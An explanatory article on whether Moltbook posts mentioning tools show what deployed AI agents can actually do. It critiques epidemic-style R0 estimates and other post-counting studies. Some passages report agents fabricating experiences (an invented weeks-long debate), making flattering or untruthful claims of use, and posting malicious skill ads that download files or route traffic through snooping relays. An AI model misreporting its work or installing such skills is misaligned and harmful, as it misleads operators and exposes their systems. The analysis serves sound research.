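# Text mentions as a measure of what deployed AI agents can do

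## What lies between mentioning a tool and being able to use it?

Deployed AI agents are language models connected to software tools and running for real users, outside laboratory tests. Since early 2026, many have also written in public, mainly on Moltbook, an internet forum that officially lets only agents post and comment. Some of their posts are about tools, such as a program the agent has installed, a script it has built, or a phone it can now control. Researchers count these posts to estimate how abilities spread among agents. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how reliably writing about a tool indicates being able to use it, and an agent may write about a tool it can't use for several reasons.

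In *Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from the forum's first week, the blogger Scott Alexander described agents that had begun to found religions, or to pretend to. Agents make tool calls when they run software to look something up or change something. Alexander asked whether the members of a religion that forbids tool calls on the Sabbath would stop making them that day. The rule covers their ordinary work as well as their time on the forum, so if they obey it, a programmer who sent an agent to Moltbook for fun should find that the agent's work on other projects stops one day a week.

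Alexander set aside the question of whether agents feel anything and looked for real causes and effects. A complaint about building a cryptocurrency site has a real cause if the agent is actually building one and such complaints become more frequent when the site has more bugs. A discussion about memory loss has a real effect if agents then write memory software that people attach to their own agents.

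The Sabbath claim would hold up only if the believers' tool calls fell further on Saturdays than those of agents outside the religion, because agents work when people give them work and many people rest at the weekend. In February 2026, four days after the forum launched, Alexander judged it "not too real yet". Most projects had attracted nobody but their founder, or one or two agents who wrote that they would help and then did nothing. He attributed this largely to the limits of the models, which he expected to lift. Claude Opus 4.5 could then complete, half the time, programming tasks that take a human about four hours. That limit has since risen, and the evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. The tool-call test applies to later agents too, even if Alexander's verdict no longer does.

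### Agents, tools, skills and the people who run them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To send an email, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, context and permissions. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside itself, such as one that searches the web or sends an email. The model writes the function's name and inputs. The harness runs the function and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next step.

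In an early hoax on Moltbook, an account in the name of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted a tender piece about Musk. Alexander judged it a fake, mainly because Grok lacked the harness (he calls it "scaffolding") that an AI needs to post there. Grok's real Twitter account had confirmed the Moltbook account as its own, but someone later admitted to having arranged the hoax through an exploit.

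A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load to follow a procedure. A skill for booking appointments might specify which calendar tool to call and what to do when two bookings clash. A skill is useless if the harness does not supply the tools its instructions rely on.

The operator is the person or organisation that configures and runs the agent. Digital Today reported that in March 2026 the forum Moltbook revised its terms to make users fully responsible for what the agents they operate do there. The new terms also disclaim any guarantee that AI-generated content is reliable, which is a reason for caution in using the posts as data.

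### How an OpenClaw agent comes to post on Moltbook

Moltbook's agents run mainly on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that the programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It works with models from several companies and runs on the user's own hardware. According to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026), OpenClaw can manage files there directly and connect to messaging apps such as Discord and Signal.

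An agent joins the forum Moltbook only after a person installs the assistant and sends it Moltbook's skill, as the German broadcaster DW explained in its guide to the site. Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, describes how this works. The operator sends the agent a short message with a link to commands that create a folder on the operator's machine and download four files into it. Other commands register an account, fetch posts and publish new ones. The agent then sends the operator a claim link, and the operator confirms ownership with a public post on Twitter, now X.

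OpenClaw agents keep a file named HEARTBEAT.md, which lists tasks to check periodically without waiting for a message from the user. One instruction in the skill is to add Moltbook to this list. If at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent downloads fresh instructions from Moltbook's server, follows them and records the time. An agent may therefore write about a tool because a check-in is due, whether or not it used the tool that day. The check-ins also make agents post at regular intervals, a pattern Li (2026) used in *The Moltbook Illusion* to look for signs of human prompting.

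The agent's other resources depend on files that never leave the operator's machine. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (Wieczorek, 2026) lists them: principles of conduct in SOUL.md, notes on the user in USER.md, instructions for particular abilities in SKILL.md, a long-term memory and a set of daily logs. Despite its name, TOOLS.md records devices such as cameras and speakers, so it covers much less than "tool" does here. Li, Han and Zhang (2026) point out in *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* that outsiders cannot reach these configuration files from Moltbook. Someone who downloaded every post on the forum would still not have a list of what any one agent has installed.

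Meta now owns and runs Moltbook, the forum Matt Schlicht launched on January 28, 2026. It announced the purchase on March 10 and brought Schlicht and co-founder Ben Parr into its AI division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Steinberger had joined OpenAI the month before. Meta holds the forum's server data, while an agent's operator and the companies whose models and services it called hold the evidence of what it did elsewhere.

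### From exposure to continued use

In a hypothetical example, an agent named Wren answers messages for a piano teacher named Ines, and a skill can book and move lessons in a calendar.

On Monday, during a scheduled check-in, Wren loads a post in which another agent recommends the skill. This is exposure, meaning that the text is now part of the model's input. Outsiders have no record of it, and Li and colleagues found no feasible way to log what an agent has been shown on Moltbook. Wren replies that the skill is a great help with lesson bookings, though nothing on Ines's computer has changed yet. The reply is a mention, which is a public text by an agent that refers to a tool, skill or ability.

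Acquisition is any lasting change that makes a tool or skill available to an agent. Wren acquires the skill on Tuesday, when Ines approves the installation and the file is saved in Wren's skill folder. If Ines had refused, Wren would no longer automatically load Monday's note about the discovery by Wednesday, because an OpenClaw agent starts each session by reading the logs from that day and the day before. Wren might still find the note by searching its memory.

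On Thursday a parent asks to move a lesson. Wren loads the skill and calls the calendar tool, and each of these events is an invocation. Success also requires the lesson to appear at the right hour and the old slot to be free again. If the skill assumes the wrong time zone, every call can finish without an error and the child can still turn up an hour early. Continued use means that Wren keeps using the skill in the weeks that follow. This might stop if Ines switches to another calendar service, because the skill would then fail and Wren would go back to asking her by message.

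When researchers say an ability is spreading, they usually mean uptake, which is acquisition followed by real use, counted across a population of agents. Mentions come early in Wren's story, but they can also come later or not at all. Ines could have installed the skill herself from ClawHub, a marketplace where OpenClaw users share thousands of skills, on the day she set Wren up. Wren might then use it every working day for a year and never write about it. An agent can also do the job without a skill. If its harness lets it run commands, a capable model can write a few lines of calendar code, use them once and discard them.

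Far more agents have registered on Moltbook than have written anything there, which illustrates the gap between having a tool and using it. Wieczorek recorded 2,852,409 registered agents on March 3, 2026. In the public archive that Li and colleagues used, which runs from late January to the end of March, 175,021 agents had posted or commented, and fewer than half of those had done so five times or more. By these figures, about one in sixteen registered agents ever wrote anything. The comparison is rough because many of the accounts may never have had a working agent behind them. Only 17,000 human owners were behind 1.5 million early registrations. Even so, the number of registrations would be a poor guide to how many agents take part. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) gives a similar later figure of about 185,000 active agents, which produced more than 4 million posts.

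Two groups of agents could mention a tool equally often even if far more agents in one group had installed it. Suppose each group has 1,000 agents. In the first, 300 agents install the calendar skill and a tenth of them post about it. In the second, 10 agents install it and post about it, and another 20 post about it without installing it. Each group produces 30 mentions, although thirty times as many agents installed the skill in the first group.

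### "I have it", "I used it", "it worked"

An agent that writes about a tool may be claiming to have it, to have used it, or to have got the intended result. One post can make all three claims. Willison quotes a post in which an agent said its operator had installed a skill called android-use and connected a Pixel 6 phone through Tailscale, a service that links devices into a private network. The agent listed what it could now do, including waking the phone, opening any app, tapping, swiping and typing. It said that in a first test it had opened Google Maps, "confirmed it worked", and then scrolled through TikTok.

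The easiest part to check is whether the agent has the skill. If it does, the file should be in the agent's skill folder and the phone should appear among the devices on the operator's Tailscale network. A file newer than the post would mean the agent announced the skill before it had it.

To confirm use, an investigator would need a trace, or a record left by the action itself. The obvious one here is the harness's log of tool calls, with the commands sent to the phone and the time of each. Neither the installed file nor the setup guide the agent linked to can confirm use. Willison found the guide useful, but it shows only that the procedure exists and that others could follow it.

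Whether the test worked depends on the state of the phone. A screenshot from that evening would help, and so would the operator's account, if he watched Maps open on his own screen. A log of calls that returned no errors would not be enough, for the same reason as with Ines's calendar.

In the post, the agent listed typing among its new abilities, but its account of the test includes no typing. A researcher who recorded typing as an ability in use would be treating a claim to have the ability as a claim to have used it. The post is also weak evidence that skills pass from agent to agent, because the agent says a human installed this one. The post may well have led other agents to the skill afterwards, but confirming that would require records from those agents.

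Alexander at first thought a post in which one agent thanked another for a workflow that had improved its work was a good example of Moltbook affecting the world. Then he noticed that the agent claimed to have spent weeks debating software architecture. No agent of the time could deliberate for weeks, and by his reckoning OpenClaw agents had existed for only a few weeks. He concluded that the agent had made the story up. The impossible detail invalidates the before-and-after comparison, and with it the claim that the workflow helped. The agent may still have adopted the workflow, but confirming that would require its files and logs.

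### Mentions as a proxy

A proxy is something easy to measure that stands in for something hard to measure. Li and colleagues wanted to predict which of Moltbook's topic forums an agent would turn to next. They could not log what agents read, so they used posting and commenting as "a natural proxy" for engagement with a forum. This works fairly well because posting in a forum is one way of engaging with it, and the proxy misses mainly the silent readers. Mentions of a calendar skill are a much weaker proxy for how many agents can manage a calendar, because the managing happens on a different machine and at a different time from the mention, if it happens at all.

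Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Careful counting does not ensure it. A library's loan records can be accurate and still be a poor measure of how much its members read, since some books go back unopened and some readers buy their own. Similarly, software could count every reference to a calendar skill in Moltbook's millions of posts without measuring how many agents can use that skill.

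The validity of that total depends on what researchers use it to measure. It is a good measure of what agents write about, and it has some value as a sign of exposure, because other agents may read each published mention. To use it as a measure of acquisition, researchers must assume that agents announce the skills they install and no others. To use it as a measure of success, they must assume that agents judge their own results correctly and report them truthfully. Researchers who have counted mentions of 47 capabilities on Moltbook make the same assumptions when they treat those counts as evidence of ability. A larger archive would not remove the need for these assumptions. Ten times as many posts would make the count of mentions steadier from week to week, but it would still leave out Wren, who uses the skill every day and never writes about it.

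## How have researchers turned posts into a measure of spreading capability?

The count of 47 capabilities comes from *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026), which applied mathematics from epidemiology to 370,737 posts that 46,872 agents wrote on Moltbook between the forum's launch on January 28 and February 8. The researchers treated mentions of a capability like cases of a disease and estimated how many further mentions each one caused. They concluded that talk of capabilities spreads between communities, persists once established, and would survive drastic attempts to suppress it.

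The researchers work on information retrieval, the field behind search engines and recommendation systems. Nobody can tell from a post whether the agent or its operator decided what to write, and much of their paper is about that problem. The capability analysis sets the problem aside, because a post can inform its readers no matter who thought of it.

### Counting mentions of 47 capabilities

The researchers searched the posts for mentions of 47 capabilities, using keyword patterns they had reviewed by hand. They classed 29 capabilities as benign (such as GitHub and Python), 11 as dual-use (such as trading and automation) and 7 as risky (such as exploits and prompt injection, which is text that manipulates an agent into ignoring its instructions). In the data, 18,350 agents (39%) mentioned at least one capability, and their mentions appeared in 1,818 of 4,257 communities.

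Most of these capabilities are much broader than a calendar skill. Current models can write Python without installing anything, and an agent might trade using many different tools. Keywords also can't easily distinguish an agent that uses injection from one that warns others about it. The paper doesn't give the patterns' error rates, which would be needed to correct the count.

The collection covers 51.7% of what Moltbook hosted at the time, and about a third of the posts had the same title and body as another post. Repetition by a single agent has little effect on the measure, because the analysis records only whether an agent ever mentioned a capability. Repetition across agents is a bigger problem, because an operator who runs fifty agents with the same instructions can add fifty agents to the count.

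Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked mentions of capabilities in posts. They write that whether an agent can do what it mentions is "a separate question we cannot answer from post data". When they say a capability spreads, they mean that more agents and communities are mentioning it.

### Where the reproduction number comes from

Epidemiologists summarise how contagious a disease is with the basic reproduction number, R₀. It is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. An outbreak can grow if R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

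Zerhoudi and colleagues use a susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model, which suits conditions that people can catch repeatedly, such as head lice. In their version, communities take the place of people. A community becomes active when at least one agent there mentions a capability, and it becomes susceptible again when the discussion stops. They report an R₀ of 3.53 for dual-use capabilities, 2.33 for benign ones and 1.26 for risky ones, and give a range of 1.2 to 1.4 for seasonal influenza as a comparison.

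All three values come from the formula R₀ = 1/(1 − f), where f is a share of the population. Let I be the share of people infected at a given moment, β the rate at which an infected person passes the condition on, and γ the rate at which infected people recover. New infections arise at the rate βI(1 − I), because only contacts with uninfected people can cause them, and recoveries occur at the rate γI. In a steady state, these two rates are equal, so β(1 − I) = γ. Since R₀ equals β/γ in this model, R₀ = 1/(1 − I).

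In *Lexical innovations are rarely passed on during one's lifetime*, Baumann and Wichmann (2024) used the same formula to study how new words spread, and they explain it without the rates. Suppose two thirds of the children in a school have lice, week after week. Since the number is stable, each case leads to one new case on average. But two thirds of the children an infected child meets already have lice, so only a third of those meetings can lead to a new case. If no other children had lice, each infected child would infect three others on average, so R₀ is 3.

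The formula therefore requires the share of people infected at one moment, once that share has stopped changing. Zerhoudi and colleagues instead defined f as the share of agents that had mentioned a capability in the group at any time before the end of the 12 days. An agent that wrote "automation" only once, on January 29, still counts on February 8.

In the school, this would mean counting every child who has ever had lice. If 5% of the children have lice in a typical week, R₀ is about 1.05. If 70% have had them at least once by the time they leave the school, the same formula gives 3.33, although the lice are no more contagious.

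A cumulative share can produce a high R₀ even when nothing spreads. Suppose agents never read each other's posts, and each has a 10% chance of mentioning a dual-use capability on any given day because of its ordinary work. After 12 days, 71.8% of them will have mentioned one at least once, and the formula gives 3.54, almost exactly the published value. The result depends on how long the researchers observe the agents, since the formula would give 1.88 after 6 days and 12.5 after 24.

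The forum wasn't in a steady state either. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that capability references were doubling about every 12 hours. They argue that the formula suits a short window because it uses observed adoption levels and doesn't rely on steady-state dynamics. But it does rely on them, because it is derived by assuming that infections and recoveries balance.

Baumann and Wichmann took more care over both conditions. They used surveys of speakers to estimate the share of people who know a word, and they measured how stable each word's frequency had been since 1950. They avoided estimating that share directly from collections of text, partly because what an author writes is a poor sample of the words the author knows. An agent's posts are likewise a poor sample of the tools it has.

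### How much the result depends on the formula

For dual-use capabilities, f is 0.717, because 71.7% of the 18,350 agents that mentioned any capability mentioned at least one in that group. R₀ is then 1 divided by 0.283, or 3.53. This calculation excludes the 28,522 agents that mentioned no capability. Including them lowers f to 0.281 and R₀ to 1.39. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that R₀ calculated this way ranges from 1.09 to 1.39 across the three groups, and write that the qualitative finding is unchanged. They justify the smaller denominator by describing the 18,350 agents as the exposed population, though an agent can read about a capability without ever mentioning one.

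They call their equation the attack-rate formula. Epidemiologists usually use that name for an equation from the SIR model, in which people who recover become immune. *The R0 package* (Obadia, Haneef and Boëlle, 2012) describes software that includes it. If everyone is susceptible at the start, R₀ = −ln(1 − f)/f, where f is the share of the population that the disease eventually infects. The SIR equation does take a cumulative share, and with f at 0.717 it gives 1.76, half the published value.

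The table compares the three calculations. The SIR column is a recalculation from the published numbers and does not appear in the paper. The shares for benign and risky capabilities follow from the published R₀.

| Group | Share of the 18,350 agents | Published R₀ | Same formula, all 46,872 agents | SIR formula, 18,350 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 71.7% | 3.53 | 1.39 | 1.76 |
| Benign | 57% | 2.33 | 1.29 | 1.48 |
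| Risky | 21% | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.12 |

The SIR values aren't correct either. Obadia and colleagues write that the equation is usable only after an epidemic has ended and requires a closed population that mixes evenly. Moltbook's population was open, with new agents arriving throughout. The comparison shows only that R₀ depends heavily on choices that researchers can't settle from the posts.

Neither formula can return a value below 1. If one agent out of 18,350 mentioned a capability and no other agent repeated it, R₀ would still be slightly above 1. Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge this and ask readers to look at how far each value lies above 1. Yet they also split the 12 days in half and present values above 1 for all three groups in both halves as confirmation, even though the formula guarantees that result.

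For prompt injection alone, researchers report an R₀ of 1.09, which they interpret to mean that new communities pick up injection references faster than existing ones stop discussing them. The number comes from 1,586 of 18,350 agents (8.6%) and doesn't measure when any community stopped discussing prompt injection.

Since R₀ here depends only on f, ranking the groups by R₀ is the same as ranking them by how many agents used at least one keyword from each list. Longer lists and more common words both raise f. If all 47 capabilities were put into one group, f would be 1, because all 18,350 agents mentioned at least one of them. The formula would then divide by zero, and R₀ would go from 3.53 to infinity without any change in the posts.

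### Growth and timing

If agents learn of capabilities from one another, the timing of their posts should show it. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that references to capabilities doubled every 11.5 to 13.0 hours, but the whole forum was also growing rapidly. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that it went from a single post on January 27 to a peak of 38,732 on January 31. That is about 15 doublings in four days, or one about every six hours. Mentions of a word that appeared in a constant share of posts would have grown just as fast during those days, even if no agent influenced another. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, which has data up to October, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia call this burst a launch transient. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 and then fell more than tenfold. To separate the spread of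 a capability from the growth of the forum, researchers would need to track the share of posts that mention it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also use the growth rate to check their R₀ values. They report that the two agree if the generation interval, the time from one mention to the next one it causes, is between 5 and 39 hours. Baumann and Wichmann give the relation R₀ = 1 + rL, where r is the growth rate and L is how long a case remains infectious. With a doubling time of 12 hours, the R₀ of 1.26 for risky mentions requires an L of about 4.5 hours, and the R₀ of 3.53 for dual-use mentions requires about 44 hours. So the methods agree only if a dual-use mention stays influential for roughly ten times as long as a risky one, which cannot be measured from the posts. If L were the same for all three groups, say 12 hours, doubling times between 11.5 and 13.0 hours would give R₀ values between 1.64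 and 1.72, so the growth data do not support the claim that dual-use capabilities spread fastest.

A better test of influence is to shuffle the times of the mentions. The researchers left unchanged which agent mentioned what in which community, reassigned the times at random, and repeated this 1,000 times. If mentions tend to follow other mentions, the real times should be more clustered than the shuffled ones. They were for dual-use capabilities (p < 0.001) and benign ones (p = 0.005). For risky capabilities, almost every shuffle was at least as clustered as the real data (p = 0.993), so this test gives no evidence that mentions of exploits and injection passed from agent to agent. The abstract still includes the risky group's 1.26 in its range for endemic spread.

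Passing the test is weaker evidence for spread than failing it is against it, because mentions can cluster in time for other reasons. A news story can prompt many agents to write about the same tool on the same afternoon. Agents also tend to post soon after joining, and 39% of those in the data posted at most once. If a group of similar agents joined a community on the same day and introduced themselves, their mentions would cluster. Shuffling would scatter those mentions across the 12 days, including days before some of the agents had registered, and the real data would look contagious by comparison.

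Obadia and colleagues write that a reproduction number is of interest when subjects transmit a disease to each other, and not in an outbreak of food poisoning, where people fall ill from a shared source. Agents on Moltbook also shared material from the start, including the skill file each downloaded to join. In *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) noticed that many agents had converged on much the same memory files. They allow that shared defaults may explain part of this, and OpenClaw supplies most of those files. They also saw agents debate alternatives, so some of the convergence may have come from discussion.

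Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that the patterns could come from agents reading each other or from operators giving their agents similar prompts, and that observation alone can't fully separate the two. They propose removing posts and tracking what happens afterwards. That experiment could settle much of the question, and the company that runs the forum is best placed to do it.

### Would the spread survive suppression?

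The claim that the mentions resist suppression rests on a calculation, because nobody tried to suppress them. Zerhoudi and colleagues modelled cuts in β, the transmission rate. Because R₀ equals β/γ, a 30% cut in β should lower R₀ by 30%, as the paper states. For dual-use capabilities, that would lower R₀ from 3.53 to 2.47, but the published value is 2.01.

Applying the cut to f instead gives 2.01, because 0.717 × 0.7 = 0.502 and 1/(1 − 0.502) = 2.01. The same substitution also seems to explain the published values for the most extreme scenario, a 70% cut combined with faster recovery. Those values are 1.12 for dual-use, 1.09 for benign and 1.03 for risky capabilities, and multiplying f by 0.15 reproduces all three.

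This changes the conclusion. The formula never returns less than 1, so no cut to f, however large, could have ended the spread in any scenario. Under the stated rule, a 70% cut to f alone gives 1.06, 0.70 and 0.38. With that cut, the dual-use value would also fall below 1 if recovery were just 6% faster. For risky capabilities, a 30% cut would be enough, because 1.26 × 0.7 is 0.88.

The paper doesn't include this recalculation, but anyone can repeat it from the published figures. The recalculation removes the evidence for the claim that spread "resists suppression", but it doesn't show that moderation would work. Its starting values still come from the cumulative share, so the corrected results are no more reliable than the R₀ values.

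### Does exposure limit how fast agents adopt tools?

Zerhoudi and colleagues did not measure ability, but they argue that their results still bear on it. They reason that an agent can't adopt a capability it has never encountered, so the rate of exposure sets an upper limit on how fast capabilities can spread. If that were right, mention counts would be useful even without data on adoption.

The study counted agents that wrote about a capability, but many more may have read about it. The count is supposed to be an upper limit on adoption, yet it leaves out readers that could adopt the capability without mentioning it. If 1,000 agents read about a calendar skill, 200 install it and 50 mention it, the count is 50, a quarter of the number that installed it.

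Measuring readers would solve that problem only for tools that agents discover on the forum. An operator can also install a skill directly, as Ines could for Wren. Exposure still precedes adoption in that case, since the agent in a sense encounters the skill when it is installed, but Moltbook has no record of that exposure.

Operators and companies can deliver tools to agents in several ways without a post. According to *@skills* (2026), the dominant registry, skills.sh, ranks skills by number of installs, and a user can add one with a single command. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) distinguishes registries that users fetch skills from, systems that push skills to agents, and package managers that install and check skills. A company can also add a tool to its harness and give it to every customer's agent in the next update. The instructions that agents fetched at their Moltbook check-ins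 were a similar channel.

*Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026), the largest record of skill adoption, shows how much can happen through such routes. It reconstructs 2,193,119 adoptions from the history of public GitHub repositories, the folders in which software projects keep their files. It counts an adoption when a skill file first appears in a repository. Skills arrived in large batches far more often than one at a time. Copying one catalogue can add more than a hundred skills, most of which may never appear in any post.

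Seddik's data also show why an average like R₀ can mislead even when copying is real. Most adoptions led to no further copies, while a small number of repositories were the source of nearly all copies, so an average over both kinds of repository describes neither well. The skill web-design-guidelines reached 972 adopters through chains of up to 12 generations of copies. The links in such chains are less certain than the dates. Where an installer had recorded the true source, Seddik's method identified it in only 26.7% of cases. Most of the errors came from crediting a large catalogue instead.

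New skills on GitHub reached few of their eventual adopters in the first week and took several weeks to reach most of them, whereas capability references on Moltbook doubled twice a day. The populations differ, since Seddik studied repositories for coding agents. Still, if adoption generally takes weeks, a limit that doubles every 12 hours soon becomes too high to be informative. Bulk delivery, by contrast, can push the spread of capability above the limit.

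A laboratory experiment in *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) suggests that contact with other agents helps mainly when it is the only way to get better procedures. Models had to schedule 16 jobs with different deadlines and profits, and they could draw on eight written procedures. In the original design, agents that could learn from peers had access to better procedures and did better than agents working alone, which had to keep the procedure they started with. When the researchers let both groups acquire any procedure independently, most of the social advantage disappeared. A deployed agent whose operator can browse a registry is closer to the second design.

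A narrower version of the argument holds. The number of agents that adopt a skill because of Moltbook posts can't exceed the number that loaded those posts. Outside researchers can't use that limit because they have no record of what agents read.

### Counting instructions

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for posts that could lead readers to act. They scored 39,026 posts from a public archive for language that tells the reader to do something. Their cues include verbs such as "run", "use" and "do", phrases of obligation such as "should" and "need to", and markers such as "steps" and "how to". The score is the number of cues divided by the length of the post. They classified every post that scored above zero as "action-inducing", a total of 7,173 posts (18.4%).

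A post needs only one cue to qualify. "I do love my new calendar skill" would count because it contains the word "do", though it gives no instructions. The method might also miss a post that consists only of a link to an installation script. Anyone can inspect the word list and repeat the count, but Manik and Wang describe no comparison with human judgements, so the share of the 7,173 posts that contain instructions is unknown.

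Manik and Wang also sorted 5,712 comments by keyword. Comments with warning words such as "unsafe" or "risky" made up a larger share of responses to action-inducing posts than of responses to other posts. The researchers interpret this as agents regulating each other. But the sample is thin, with about one comment for every seven posts, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues collected more than ten per post. Topic could also explain the difference, because a post about running a script is more likely than a poem to raise questions of safety, even if it doesn't tell anyone to run the script.

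Manik and Wang say they had no access to tool use or the results of any action, and do not know whether any agent followed the instructions. They describe their score as a measure of the language's potential to induce action. For estimating how skills spread, the score is closest to a measure of supply, or roughly how often agents offer each other something to do.

### Replies from agents that say they will use a tip

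A reply comes closer to adoption, because its author has at least responded to something specific. In *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared Moltbook with communities where people teach each other. They began with 68,228 posts from the forum's first 12 days and removed automated spam, most of it about minting crypto tokens, which left 28,683. They used title keywords to identify 1,755 of these as being about how to do or build something. That is 6%, a third of the share that Manik and Wang classed as action-inducing on the same forum. The difference suggests how much such figures depend on the definition.

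Posts about how to do things drew an average of 181 comments, compared with 44 for posts about concepts. Comment counts varied widely, and one tutorial on turning emails into podcasts had about 74,000. A high comment count is little evidence of what readers did with the advice, so the researchers also read some of the comments.

Two authors independently coded 138 comments from five threads and agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.78). The largest category was validation, at 22%, with comments such as "This analogy is gold". Spam made up 19%, and comments that extended an idea made up 18%. In 12% of the comments (about 17), the agent applied what it had read or said that it would, as in "Saving this to my local learnings". These comments are the nearest thing in the study to evidence of uptake.

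The sample can't support an estimate for the whole forum. Two of the five threads were skill tutorials with more than 1,000 comments each, chosen for their high engagement, and the researchers read only the first 25 to 30 comments in each thread. Early replies to a popular tutorial may be unusually enthusiastic. The categories could also miss some cases of application. Comments in languages other than English have their own category, at 9%, and the percentages add up to 100, so a comment in Chinese from an agent saying it had saved a tip may not be counted as application.

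Chen and colleagues separate three things people might mean when they say an agent learns: it writes in ways that resemble learning, it changes how it operates (for instance, by saving information to memory), or it comes to understand something. They study the writing. They also claim some evidence of changed operation, from agents that refer to earlier posts, but make no claim about understanding.

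The comment "Saving this to my local learnings" describes a change in how the agent operates. If the agent did save the tip, a file on its operator's machine changed at about the time of the comment, and the operator could check it. The researchers could see only the comment. Language models also very readily produce agreeable replies, as Chen and colleagues point out when discussing validation, and a promise to save a tip is one such reply. Even a tip that is saved may have no effect. Wren, for example, could save excellent advice about rescheduling piano lessons but lack the calendar tool needed to follow it.

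## Who or what causes an agent to post about a tool?

Suppose an agent, Wren, posts on Moltbook that its calendar skill saves its user, Ines, an hour a week. Wren may have used the skill and then written about it. Ines could also have typed the sentence and told Wren to publish it. A scheduled check-in could have prompted Wren to post when it had nothing to report, or Wren could be repeating what another agent wrote. The skill's developer could also be paying Ines for the advertisement. Readers can't tell which of these happened from the post alone, because the sentence would be the same in every case.

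### Operators who dictate and operators who steer

*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel et al., 2026) reports interviews with 11 people who run agents on Moltbook and a survey of 53, both conducted in the summer of 2026. These operators said they influenced their agents mostly through instructions, source material and limits. One man used his agent to promote his professional platform. He hardly cared what it posted, provided the posts gained karma (the forum's reputation score) and nobody reported them as spam. Asked about the arrangement, his agent replied, "The strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". An agent with instructions like these may well recommend its operator's product without having used it.

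Moltbook doesn't record whether a person drafted or edited a post, so Lai and colleagues couldn't check how often operators dictate the text. In the forum's first days, anyone with an agent's access key could post under its name, even without a working agent, as Li describes in *The Moltbook Illusion*. Moltbook added a CAPTCHA in early February, but the AI security company 10a Labs notes in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that people can solve it by hand or with a language model and then post by script.

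Operators also affect how much their agents write. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week. Five used the same model and differed only in the file that describes the agent's personality. The one designed to explain things averaged 261 words per post or comment, and the one told to speak rarely averaged 9. With only one agent per personality, small differences could be chance, but a gap this large is unlikely to be. Longer posts have more room to name tools, so a talkative agent will tend to add more to a mention count than a terse one with the same tools.

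### Check-ins, shared instructions and imitation

*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines what an OpenClaw agent's model receives each time the agent writes on Moltbook. For the agent inspected, the harness supplied about 25,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) before any forum post. About 8,000 of those described the agent's tools. A typical post that the agent might be answering took up less than 1% of the total.

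The model's context therefore contains descriptions of all its tools whenever it writes, including those it has never called. This makes tools an easy subject when the agent has little else to post about. A mention made for this reason is some evidence that the agent has the tool, but not that the agent has used it.

Shared instructions also affect when and how agents post. Dube and colleagues found that the instructions agents fetch from Moltbook at each check-in rank replying, upvoting and commenting above writing a new post. Moltbook's skill file also suggests topics, such as something the agent helped its human with that day. An agent that did nothing for its human that day can't follow this suggestion truthfully. Li found that only 2.5% of 226,938 posts matched the suggested topics, but those posts received about five times as many upvotes as the rest, so other agents were probably more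 likely to see them.

When agents are given the same instructions, they can appear to be copying each other. The skill file contains the phrase "my human", and *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found it in roughly 9.4% of messages from the forum's first three and a half days. Someone who tracked the phrase as if it were a capability might conclude that agents were learning it from each other, when many had downloaded the same file.

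Agents also respond to what they read. According to Dube and colleagues, a post from the feed enters the model's input for one session and then disappears unless the agent saves it. An agent can read about a skill, write enthusiastically about it and have no record of it at the next check-in. Dube and colleagues argue that much of what other researchers have called learning on Moltbook may be this short-lived effect. The software makes that plausible, but they didn't test it by changing what agents read.

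### Advertisements and spam

Some posts about tools are advertisements, and some of these are malicious. 10a Labs found a post that announced a new skill and asked for beta testers, with a command that would download a file from an outside server into the agent's permanent skill folder. Another offered free access to Claude Opus 4.5 through a relay, whose owner could have read everything the agent sent. The company classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts (1.5%) as malicious. Whoever writes such a post doesn't need to have the skill it advertises.

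Warnings about these traps also add to the count. 10a Labs found that the security of shared code, including malicious skills, was the third-largest topic among posts with more than 50 comments. A dangerous skill could therefore get many mentions from agents that have refused to install it.

The largest bursts came from scripts. On January 31, two accounts, probably controlled by one person, published 7,179 spam posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. Counting agents instead of posts reduces this spam to two accounts.

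### Can anyone tell who is behind a single post?

For each post, Zerhoudi and colleagues define a hidden value z, which is 0 if the agent produced the post autonomously and 1 if a human directed it. They argue that an outsider cannot determine z, because an outsider has only the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies.

The argument starts from any post that an agent produced on its own. An operator could instead have privately told the agent in advance to write about the same topic, in the style of the same community, at about the same time. The instruction could specify the exact words, so it could lead to an identical post. Outsiders never see the instruction, and everything they do see is consistent with both histories, so they can't work out z.

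In practice, an agent's instructions range from "be helpful" to a finished text with a posting time. Zerhoudi and colleagues use two categories because if observers can't tell the extremes apart, they can't sort the cases in between either. They call the result a conjecture.

The argument rules out certainty, but a post can still be evidence of what caused it, because some possible explanations are far more likely than others. For example, an agent could in principle have decided by itself to publish 4,999 nearly identical posts in a minute, but that is very unlikely. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept that groups of agents can differ in measurable ways even when the cause of an individual post can't be determined. They add that a platform could partly solve the problem by disclosing agents' instructions.

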